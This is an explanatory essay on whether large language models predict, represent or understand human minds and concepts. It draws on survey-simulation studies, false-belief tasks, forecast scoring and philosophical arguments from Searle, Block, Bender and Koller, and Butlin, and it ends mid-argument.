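# Can language models model human minds, and what counts as understanding a concept?

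## The questions and the background they need

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, largely from text that people wrote. Such models can now predict many human answers and choices. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how the models make these predictions. They might use a model of the minds that produced the text, or a large set of regularities in what people tend to say and do. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about words, since "understand" and "model" each have several meanings.

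In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to predict answers to a yearly survey of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. For each of the 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 wave, they gave the model a demographic profile and 258 earlier answers, and asked it to answer 22 questions planned for 2026 as that person would. They registered the predictions on 8 July 2026, before the survey went out. One question asked how satisfied people were with the businesses in or near their neighbourhood, with five options from "not at all" to "extremely satisfied". On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated answers averaged 0.55, as did the answers of the 1,161 residents reached by the 2026 wave. GPT-4.1 cannot have been repeating a result from its training text, because neither the question nor its answer scale had appeared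 in an earlier wave, and the team registered its predictions before anyone had answered.

The average doesn't yet show much about GPT-4.1's grasp of those residents' minds, because a system could arrive at it in several ways. It might work out what a particular resident thinks of the shops on her street, or it might have absorbed the fact (if it is one) that people tend to answer satisfaction questions a little above the middle. The other results are mixed. GPT-4.1's answers correctly implied that city residents would be less satisfied than county residents, with a predicted gap of 0.65 standard deviations and an actual gap of 0.48. A single all-purpose average could not have produced that difference. But the simulated answers varied much less than the real ones, with a variance of 0.03 against 0.07. They also implied that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland,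 when 56% knew nothing about it. That error would be surprising from a system that works by keeping track of what people know, though one error doesn't rule out that GPT-4.1 works that way.

The topic raises three questions, which are whether a language model can predict people's behavior, whether it represents their mental states, and whether it understands the concepts it uses about them, such as satisfaction or belief. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. An insurer's tables predict how many drivers will crash next year but contain nothing about what any driver wants. A good novelist may understand why people act as they do and still guess survey results poorly. A system could track where a character in a story thinks the keys are, yet misapply the concept of belief elsewhere, for instance by describing a false belief as something the character knows.

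A concept is what a thinker uses to think about a thing or kind, such as "rash" or "belief". A mental state is a condition of someone's mind that can affect what they do. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) list purpose, knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. A representation is something inside a system that stands for something else, as a mark on a walker's map stands for a church, and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. Premack and Woodruff, who introduced the phrase, called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them yields predictions.

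### How training works, and why fluency settles little

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network takes in a run of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable.

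The usual measure of a network's prediction error is cross-entropy, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. Suppose a story runs "Sally looked in the" and the next word is "basket". If the network gave "basket" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and if it gave 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Training makes small corrections to the network to reduce this loss. After many such corrections over an enormous body of text, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly.

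That stage is called pretraining. In instruction tuning, developers then train the network on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training steers the model towards responses that raters prefer. Reasoning models get further training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this later training changes the same weights that hold what the network learned in pretraining, so it is not a filter that can be removed to leave a neutral model. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. GPT-4.1's main Baltimore forecasts came from its existing weights and what the team had put in the prompt.

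This procedure doesn't directly check for understanding. Pretraining favours whatever makes the next token more probable, so a network can learn to write fluently about jealousy by any means that improves its predictions. Training on ratings also favours prose that people like, and Lin notes that it encourages reassuring answers in the first person. We would therefore expect a system to write fluently about minds whether or not it represents them. Fluency also doesn't show that a system can predict people's answers. In the Baltimore study, 85% of the simulated respondents gave the plausible answer that they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of the real ones.

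A simple training objective also doesn't imply simple internal processing. Keller and Eisenmann argue this against critics who hold that a system trained to predict tokens can only string symbols together according to how often they occur together. Evolution, for example, selects for survival and reproduction, but it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Similarly, a network could lower its loss on stories by tracking what the characters believe. It could also do so by learning the wording of many similar stories, and the objective doesn't favor either method. The evolutionary comparison shows that rich internal processing is possible in principle, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given network has it.

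### The false-belief task

Psychologists faced this difficulty with animals and children long before there were language models to test. Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. Perhaps she thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. But she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events or choosing what she would have done herself. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

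*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) recounts how commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, described what a better test would need. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and someone comes in looking for food. An observer who expects the newcomer to try the basket may be reasoning about the newcomer's beliefs, or may simply know where the chocolate is. The two kinds of reasoning lead to different predictions only when the newcomer's belief is false.

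Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test on this principle in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used the same method to compare autistic children with children who had Down's syndrome and with typically developing children. Their simplified version became the standard one:

1. Sally puts an object, say a chocolate, in her basket and leaves.
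2. While she is away, Anne takes the chocolate out of the basket and puts it in a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the chocolate.

The right answer is the basket. A child who goes by where the chocolate really is will say the box, so the two ways of predicting now give different answers. Control questions, such as where the chocolate was at the start, check that the child has followed the story.

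Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine on two stories of this form. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds' mistakes coincided with forgetting the first location, so forgetting does not explain most of the errors.

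A less famous part of the experiment is arguably more informative. Later in the story, the character wanted either to deceive a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. He still believed it was in the first place, so he should send the friend there and the rival to the second place, where, unknown to him, the object actually was. Of the children who had answered the search question correctly, 85% also got this right. They had combined the belief they attributed to him with a new intention and worked out a new action, which is hard to do with a memorised answer to "where will he look?"

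A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one. Bloom and German point out that the child must follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a version that involves an outdated photograph instead of a false belief. Failure may therefore come from the demands of the task, and Bloom and German think it is a mistake to conclude that three-year-olds have no theory of mind. Bloom and German do regard success as informative in a two-year-old or a chimpanzee. Success is weaker evidence for a language model, because its training text probably included the published stories in much the same words.

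### Correlation and average error

Comparing models with real people raises the different problem of how to score forecasts. The same forecasts can score well on one common measure and badly on another. The average error is the typical distance between forecast and answer, whether the forecast was too high or too low. The correlation measures whether the forecasts rise and fall with the answers. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

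Imagine five people who rate their local shops from 0 to 100, and two forecasters who try to guess each rating.

| Person | Actual rating | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 61 | 30 |
| Ben | 55 | 59 | 35 |
| Chloe | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Dev | 65 | 59 | 45 |
| Ella | 70 | 61 | 50 |
| **Average error** | | **6** | **20** |
| **Correlation** | | **0** | **1** |

To find the correlation, take each person's distance from the average rating and multiply it by the distance of that person's forecast from the average forecast. For A, both averages are 60. Ana's rating is 10 below and her forecast 1 above, which gives −10. The others give 5, 0, −5 and 10. The sum is zero, and so is the correlation. (When the sum is not zero, dividing it by the square root of the product of the two sets of summed squared distances puts it on the scale from −1 to 1.)

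A's predictions have a small average error and match the group's average exactly, but they don't show who likes the shops and who doesn't. Someone who knew only that shop ratings are usually around 60 could do as well. B's predictions are 20 points too low for everybody, but they put all five people in the right order.

Something similar happens with real models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict whether each of 340 Americans agreed that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large errors more heavily. But it also had the largest average error, nearly one point on a five-point scale. It predicted that 34% of people would disagree, when only 4% did.

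The meaning of a correlation also depends on the units it is computed across. Bafna and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.71 between predicted and observed averages across the 22 questions, with a median error of 0.06 on the 0–1 scale. GPT-4.1 was fairly good at predicting which questions would draw high answers and which would draw low ones. We can't tell from this correlation whether it was right about any individual, because the 2026 survey drew a fresh sample and the simulated respondents had no real counterparts in it.

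Accurate totals also don't guarantee believable individual respondents. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared whole sets of answers to 100 questions and measured how far real respondents were from their nearest simulated counterparts. Under the main settings, all six models did worse than a procedure that drew each answer at random from the human totals, independently of the other answers. The procedure had an advantage because it used the human totals, but it made no attempt to represent a person.

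### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Philosophical argument can establish what would count as understanding a concept or modelling a mind, but not whether a particular network qualifies. Researchers can investigate that with controlled tests, in which they change one feature of a story, definition or game, such as whether Sally saw the chocolate move, and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. These tests provide evidence about representation and understanding by ruling out shortcuts one at a time, so a model that passes may still be using a shortcut the researchers didn't think of. Comparing the model's answers with recorded human behaviour most directly measures how accurately it predicts people, which people it predicts well, and how far its accuracy extends beyond familiar cases. This usually doesn't show how the model makes its predictions. Researchers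 can also look inside the network for activity that carries information about what a character believes, then alter that activity to see whether the answer changes as they predicted. This is the most direct evidence available on whether a model represents mental states, but it holds only for the networks and tasks examined.

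## Philosophical accounts of understanding a concept

Suppose a language model correctly answers a hundred questions about Sally and her chocolate. Two researchers could agree about every answer and still disagree about whether the model understands what a belief is, because they have different views of what understanding is. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort these views into a framework without arguing for any one of them. They want researchers to say which view a claim about understanding relies on, so that people who agree on the facts can see where they differ.

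Some philosophical accounts treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. On this view, a question about understanding should specify both. "Do language models understand people?" specifies neither precisely. The system could be GPT-4.1 alone, or GPT-4.1 with a Baltimore resident's earlier answers in its prompt. The target could be the word "satisfied", the state of being satisfied, or one particular resident.

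### Two ways to predict a fall

The framework's main example compares two simple systems that take a number of seconds and give the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a table of observed distances for a finite set of times. EQUATION computes d = 0.5gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On the same assessment, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the objects in LOOK-UP's table.

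On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representations or procedures, so EQUATION understands falling objects better than LOOK-UP does, despite its lower score. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, including that an object falls four times as far in twice the time. LOOK-UP has only separate entries, and although a person could work out the relationship from them, LOOK-UP does not represent it.

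On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, so whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands better depends on which performances count. If only the score on that one assessment matters, LOOK-UP does better. But Chen and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat a benchmark as a sign of a more general ability, which they test with cases the system hasn't met. If the table has no entry for 2.37 seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives 27.5 metres. An ability-based account that counts new cases therefore also favours EQUATION. EQUATION's advantage grows if the conditions change. To predict falls on the Moon, where g is about 1.6, a user would have to change one number in EQUATION but replace every entry in LOOK-UP.

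Both accounts have difficulties. A defender of the model-based account must say which internal properties matter, and must deal with information that a system encodes but doesn't use properly. If a woman's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but she constantly misapplied it, most of us would hesitate to say that she understands the law. The ability-based account faces the problem that any finite set of answers is consistent with several different abilities. If EQUATION does well on falls in a vacuum, it may have some grasp of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects in a vacuum. Looking inside the system is one way to decide between these, so a researcher who cares only about abilities may still want to know how the system works.

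Some philosophers think understanding also requires a certain kind of history. An AI therapist might learn about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Another woman, Alex B., might be so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in the same state. Its internal representations and advice would then fit both women equally well. If the system understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met, then understanding depends partly on how the system reached its current state.

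A history requirement distinguishes the two falling-object systems less clearly. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to particular falling objects, but this supports only a narrow claim about those cases, not the claim that it understands gravity. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history, but a formula that fits so well was probably based partly on measurements too.

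Others add conscious experience as a requirement. This doesn't distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, since there is no reason to think that either has any.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gives the best-known argument that correct answers are not enough to show understanding. He considered programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate it, they answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could do the same, and some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

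Searle imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols purely by shape. Without his knowing it, the people outside regard the symbols they send in as questions and those he sends out as answers. His answers become as good as a native speaker's. The argument can be set out in four steps:

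1. By following the rules, the man runs a program that answers as well as a native speaker.
2. The man understands no Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough to produce an understanding of Chinese, the man would understand it.
4. Therefore, running the program is not enough to produce an understanding of Chinese.

The third step rests on the idea that no computer, considered simply as a computer, has anything the man lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a later remark in which Searle states this more directly.

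Defenders of the systems reply accept premise 2 and reject premise 3. They say the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either, because it is just a part of him.

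That last step is doubtful. A laptop can emulate an old games console, and the emulated console will run games that the laptop's own software can't open. Similarly, a process that understands Chinese might run inside a man who sincerely says that he doesn't. Searle considers a version of this idea and replies that the Chinese subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", while the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. But that describes the symbols as the man sees them, and the dispute is about whether the process has anything more. Searle is right, though, that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think that the system understands. Its defenders point to the quality of the answers, but Searle meant his argument to show that good answers aren't enough. So nobody has proved premise 3 or shown it to be false.

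Searle thought that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He held that the brain's physical and chemical powers produce understanding, not any program that it runs. Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that his argument covers neural networks as well as programs with explicit rules. Anyone who accepts the argument must deny that a language model's computations alone give it understanding, however well it performs and whatever researchers find inside it. The argument therefore can't distinguish a good model of the mind from a bad one, since it applies equally to LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

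### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argued that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because of how they do it. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says.

He described a machine that converses by retrieval. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type within an hour. A very large team could in principle list all of those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next remark, the machine searches for conversations that begin with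 all three sentences, and so on. The argument then runs:

1. The machine can respond sensibly to anything that a judge types during the hour.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. Therefore, the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, which also depends on how the responses come about.

To support the second premise, Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list.

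One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold for every logically possible case, including physically impossible ones. His opponent could amend the definition to require that an intelligent system respond sensibly without storing so many cases. But the amended definition would make intelligence depend partly on a system's internal processing, as Block argues it does.

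In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects the argument on different grounds. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks that this shows in its use of language rather than in its inner processes. On his view, Block was wrong to suppose that the machine speaks as an intelligent person does, so premise 1 doesn't establish what Block's argument requires.

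I think the machine is a good counterexample to a definition but a weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence. It would have to store too many conversations to be built, which also implies that no real system handles open-ended conversation by retrieval alone. A smaller design that Block also mentions is a more realistic worry. It would combine a modest store of prepared conversations with the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which picked out words such as "father" and replied with a psychiatrist's stock questions. A language model might work somewhat like this on some topics, using a few shallow rules to adapt many remembered passages. If so, its answers in unfamiliar cases are more informative about whether it understands a concept than its answers in familiar ones.

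Block also gives the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. A performance misleads us about the performer's intelligence to the extent that it echoes someone else's. This is a serious concern about a system that learns from human writing, since a model's subtle remarks about jealousy may owe their subtlety to a novelist. But Block thinks a machine with general means of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, not just an echo of its makers', even if its processing didn't resemble ours.

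### Recombination and inference

Philosophers have also set out conditions for having a particular concept. Gareth Evans proposed one, the Generality Constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that *a* is F and has a concept of being G, she must be able to think that *a* is G. Likewise, if she can think about *b*, she must be able to think that *b* is F.

Suppose a system can represent that Sally believes the chocolate is in the basket, and can also represent Anne and the box. If it has the concept of belief, it should also be able to represent that Anne believes the chocolate is in the box, or that Sally believes Anne is honest. If it can represent only Sally's belief about the basket, it has probably learned a response to a familiar story, like a child who can recite "Paris is the capital of France" but doesn't understand "Rome is the capital of Italy".

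Evans's condition is about thoughts, and a system can produce a new sentence without having the corresponding thought. Language models can put almost any name in front of "believes that" and continue the sentence, but this doesn't show that they meet the condition. One way to test for the thought is to see what the system can do with the new combination. If it understands that Anne believes the chocolate is in the box, it should be able to say where she will look for it.

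Conceptual-role semantics holds that a concept has its meaning because of its relations to other concepts, including the inferences it takes part in. Block later defended a view of this kind in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). Part of the role of "believes" is that someone who believes the chocolate is in the basket, and wants it, will tend to look there. Another part is that her believing this doesn't let us infer that the chocolate is there, whereas her knowing it would. A system that made the inference in both cases would lack the ordinary concept of belief, even if it often used the word.

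Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply this view to language models and conclude that the models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They add that researchers have to examine a model's internal states to settle the matter, and can't rely on its architecture, training data or objective, because a conceptual role depends on how those states relate to one another. The view also fits concepts that nobody acquires by pointing at examples, such as justice, prime numbers and quarks, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) mentions.

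One difficulty for the view is saying which inferences matter. A dermatologist infers far more from "rash" than her patient does, and if every difference counted, they would have different concepts, which would make it hard to explain how they communicate. A second difficulty is that the same pattern of relations might fit more than one subject. The AI therapist's internal states fitted Alex and Alex B. equally well, so something besides the pattern had to make them states about Alex.

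### Whether text supplies a connection to the world

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, raised a version of this problem in 1990. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, without knowing any other language, would find that every definition led only to more symbols they didn't understand. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to something other than symbols. He called it the symbol grounding problem to explain how they do so, and how a system's symbols could be meaningful in themselves and not only to the people who interpret them. According to Mollo and Millière, Harnad directed the argument only at symbolic AI, programs that manipulate discrete symbols by explicit rules. He hoped that combining such programs with neural networks would solve the problem.

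Bender and Koller (2020) extended the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. To understand an expression, on their account, is to recover the intent. Intents are usually about things outside language, such as a window someone wants opened.

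They illustrate the argument with two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar places. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer. The underlying argument has three premises:

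1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A system that learns only from form encounters the expressions and never what they relate to.
3. A system can't learn such a relation from the expressions alone.
4. Therefore, a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill reject the first premise because they think much of meaning lies in relations among concepts. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, answer that human conceptual roles depend on perception, action and social practice. A model might copy the pattern of those roles without having what gives them meaning in people. This reply would be stronger with an independent argument that the pattern has no meaning of its own, because Piantadosi and Hill deny that claim.

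The second premise is true of the octopus but not of most current language models. Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings, and accept that other kinds of data could supply some meaning. People's ratings of answers are arguably such data, and many models also learn from images. Some write code and receive the results of running it. As van Duijn and colleagues observe, a system that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". However, this feedback usually arrives as text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers use it in further training.

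Floridi and colleagues reply that a digital image is just another representation that people have made, so a model that matches "Paris" to pixels still hasn't connected the word to the city. But human vision also works on signals, from the retina, and we don't conclude that we see only the signals. Floridi and colleagues rightly say that human contact with the world is richer, but this suggests a difference of degree, whereas they claim that language models bypass the grounding problem without solving any of it.

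Searle would also deny that adding cameras produces understanding, but for a different reason. He imagined himself inside a robot, where some of the incoming symbols came from a camera and some of the outgoing ones moved the robot's arms. He said he would still be matching shapes without knowing what any of them meant.

The dispute over premise 3 is about what text contains. Floridi and colleagues argue that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. In their view, the model relies on connections between words and the world that writers made through their own experience. Their opponents can accept this description and still deny that second-hand connections are worthless. People refer to distant galaxies and dead mathematicians they know about only through other people's words. Some philosophers think a language model can inherit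 reference from a community of speakers in the same way.

Text also carries much of the world's structure. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a small grid world written as text. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the whole world, but it failed when they scrambled the directions so that the relations between them no longer held. This suggests that the model had learned how directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples to tell which direction was which. Because the grid was itself text, the experiment doesn't show that the model connected direction words to real space.

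Bender and Koller also predicted that a system that knows only form would fail when a conversation required it to solve new practical problems. This prediction has not held up well. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, answered their bear question with "You're not going to get away with this!", but current models answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up. But EQUATION handles unlimited cases with a short formula and memorises none of them, so memorising isn't the only alternative to meaning. The success of current models doesn't refute the full argument, partly because those models learn from more than form. Bender and Koller could also say, as they did about machine translation, that good answers don't require meaning in their sense, but then their claim about meaning would no longer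 predict what a model will be unable to do.

For mental concepts, there is a further reason to doubt premise 3. Beliefs and desires help cause nearly everything people write, whereas strawberries leave traces in text only when someone writes about them. A text-only system is thus in closer causal contact with its writers' minds than with strawberries. People, too, have to work out each other's beliefs from words and actions. Bender and Koller agree that text reflects its writers' intents, but consider it hopeless to reconstruct those intents from the text alone. Yet much writing, including novels, records both what someone said and what they were trying to bring about. Bender and Koller allow that if a collection of computer programs includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, a learner equipped to recognise the tests could partly ground the meaning of the code. Novels may contain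 something similar for the language of belief and desire.

### Whether understanding requires experience

On one view, a person can't fully understand love without having experienced it. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. Turner points out that the mother isn't correcting her daughter's vocabulary. The daughter may use the word properly and draw all the usual inferences, but she lacks the experience.

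The view is most plausible for emotions. To understand a friend's grief, it seems, we have to take up her point of view, and someone who has never felt loss may be unable to do so. Experience also seems to help with more ordinary subjects. Many people know that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, and understand this better once they have seen a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. The view may also explain some of the Chinese room's appeal. A Chinese speaker reading a story has an experience that the man with the rulebook doesn't, and readers who imagine themselves in the room may be responding to that difference.

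A feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. This is a reason not to equate understanding with the feeling, but it doesn't settle whether someone must have grieved to understand grief. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that consciousness isn't necessary for understanding language. Requiring experience also seems less compelling for belief than for grief, since believing that one's keys are on the table doesn't feel like anything in particular.

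Experience might help cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps a person must have loved to form the right internal representation of love, but the understanding consists in the representation. If so, a system without experiences could in principle acquire the representation by another route, and researchers could look for it. The stronger claim, that experience is part of understanding, is much harder to investigate because there is no agreed way to measure experience in a machine. It could still be true, and then a model might pass every available test without understanding grief.

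### Four criteria

These arguments suggest four things to look for in the evidence about a concept such as belief.

**Breadth of correct use.** The system applies the concept correctly to many subjects and in new combinations, as the Generality Constraint requires. For example, it can reason about both a juror's beliefs about a witness and Sally's beliefs about the chocolate.

**Correct response to changed conditions.** The answer changes correctly when a relevant fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. If Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the chocolate from the basket to the box, Sally will look in the box. If Anne is wearing a hat but Sally doesn't see the move, Sally will still look in the basket.

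**An internal representation that the system uses.** The system internally represents what Sally believes and uses that representation to reach its answer. Information that is present but unused doesn't count.

**A connection to the subject matter.** The system's states owe their character to real beliefs, whether through text, perception or dealings with people.

The accounts disagree about whether each criterion is part of what understanding is or only a sign of it.

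| View | Breadth | Changed conditions | Working representation | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability-based | Part of understanding | Part of understanding | Sign only | Not required |
| Model-based, including Piantadosi and Hill | Sign only | Sign only | Part of understanding | Not required |
| Either, with a history requirement | As above | As above | As above | Required |
| Bender and Koller | Sign only | Sign only | Not enough by itself | Required |
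| Searle, for computer programs | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |

Block's argument was about intelligence in general, but applied to concepts, it implies that the first two criteria are not sufficient and that internal processing also matters. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience can accept all four criteria, but none of them measures that experience.

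## Does communication require shared concepts?

So far the question has been whether one system understands a concept. Most people who talk to a language model care more about whether it understands them. Suppose a woman types "I have a rash" to a medical chatbot, which asks how long she has had it. Many philosophers hold that an exchange like this can succeed only if both parties have the same concept of a rash. If they are right, a language model that lacks human concepts can't understand what people tell it, however sensible its replies. The main argument runs:

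1. The woman is trying to convey the thought that she has a rash.
2. The chatbot understands her only if it arrives at that thought.
3. Nothing can think that someone has a rash without a concept of a rash.
4. Therefore, the chatbot understands her only if it has the concept she used.

Disagreement is another reason to think communication requires shared concepts. If a family doctor says a mark is a rash and a dermatologist says it isn't, they contradict each other only if they mean the same thing by "rash"; otherwise, both could be right.

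Opponents usually reject the second step. They think less can be enough for understanding, such as arriving at a similar thought or responding in a way that serves both parties' purposes. "The same concept" can also mean several things, and the argument is much more plausible on some meanings than others.

### Content and conception

In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asked whether machines could share human concepts. He distinguished three ways in which concepts can differ, including in content and in conception. A concept's content is what it refers to, and a thinker's conception is the information she associates with the concept. A Leibniz scholar and someone who knows only that Leibniz was a philosopher have very different conceptions of him, but they are thinking about the same man, and the non-scholar can follow much of what the scholar says.

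Cognitive significance is harder to explain. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance for a thinker if it is obvious to her that they refer to the same thing. Butlin takes an example from the philosopher Brian Loar. Two people are watching a man on television and haven't realised that they also see him on the train every morning. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other thinks she means the man on the train. Both are thinking about the same person, but the listener has misunderstood.

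The claim that communication requires shared concepts has a weak reading, on which the two parties need concepts with the same content, and a strong reading, on which they also need much the same conception. The four-step argument supports only the weak reading, since people with very different information can think the same thing about the same subject. The strong reading would imply that most conversations between dermatologists and their patients fail as communication, because their conceptions of skin diseases differ so much. Loar's example suggests that the weak reading needs an extra condition about cognitive significance, but the problem arises mainly with words like "he" and "that", and not with words like "beech", where we don't normally have to work out which trees the speaker means.

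In *Mechanisms of alignment*, the psychologists Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod (2022) describe mutual understanding in stronger terms, saying that speakers reach it when they focus on the same aspects of the world and conceptualise them in the same way. They cite an experiment in which partners described their positions in a maze to each other and, by repeating each other's wording, converged on one way of describing it, for instance as a grid or as a set of lines. They expect aligning on a concept like freedom to take more work than aligning on a lamp that both speakers can see. The maze experiment is good evidence that conversation brings conceptions closer together. It doesn't show that communication requires matching conceptions, because the partners presumably had to understand each other to some extent before they converged.

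### How people with partial knowledge share content

One difficulty for the weak reading is that if someone knows very little about a subject, it is unclear what makes her concept refer to that subject. Hilary Putnam (1975) gave himself as an example. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and everything he knew about elms was also true of beeches. But when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because other English speakers could tell the difference and he used the word as they did.

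Tyler Burge (1979) imagined a patient who knows many ordinary facts about arthritis but thinks he has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. This suggests that he had a false belief about arthritis all along. If his concept had referred to some wider condition, his belief might have been true and the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

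Social externalism generalises from these cases to the claim that the content of the concept a person expresses with a word depends partly on what the word means in her community. Philosophers disagree about how this works. On the oldest account, non-experts defer to experts, meaning that they would change how they use the word if an expert corrected them. On another, a speaker joins a tradition of use by treating her concept as automatically about whatever the word is about. On a third, people rely on each other as instruments for detecting things. If you can identify a curlew's call and I think "curlew" whenever you tell me there is one, my concept tracks curlews through you.

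Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, point out that this depends on how people happen to behave. If English speakers had ignored experts and stood by their own definitions, Burge's patient would have had a private concept and a true belief. So whether a machine shares content with its users in this way depends on how it uses words, and we can't assume it does merely because its output is in English.

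### A medical chatbot and a text predictor

Butlin argued that a chatbot could share content with its users in all three ways. Suppose a patient has a mark on her arm from a felt-tip pen, and the chatbot calls it a tattoo. If she explains that a tattoo is ink in the skin and the chatbot then uses the word correctly, it shows the kind of deference Burge described. The chatbot can also track headaches by registering one when a user reports it, as a person can track curlews through a friend.

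But Butlin didn't think this was true of every system that produces English. He thought that a medical chatbot could have the concept of a rash and that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 trained only to predict text, could not. His argument depends on a theory of representation that ties content to function:

1. An internal state represents rashes only if its function is to carry information about rashes.
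2. The functions of a system's parts derive from the function of the whole system.
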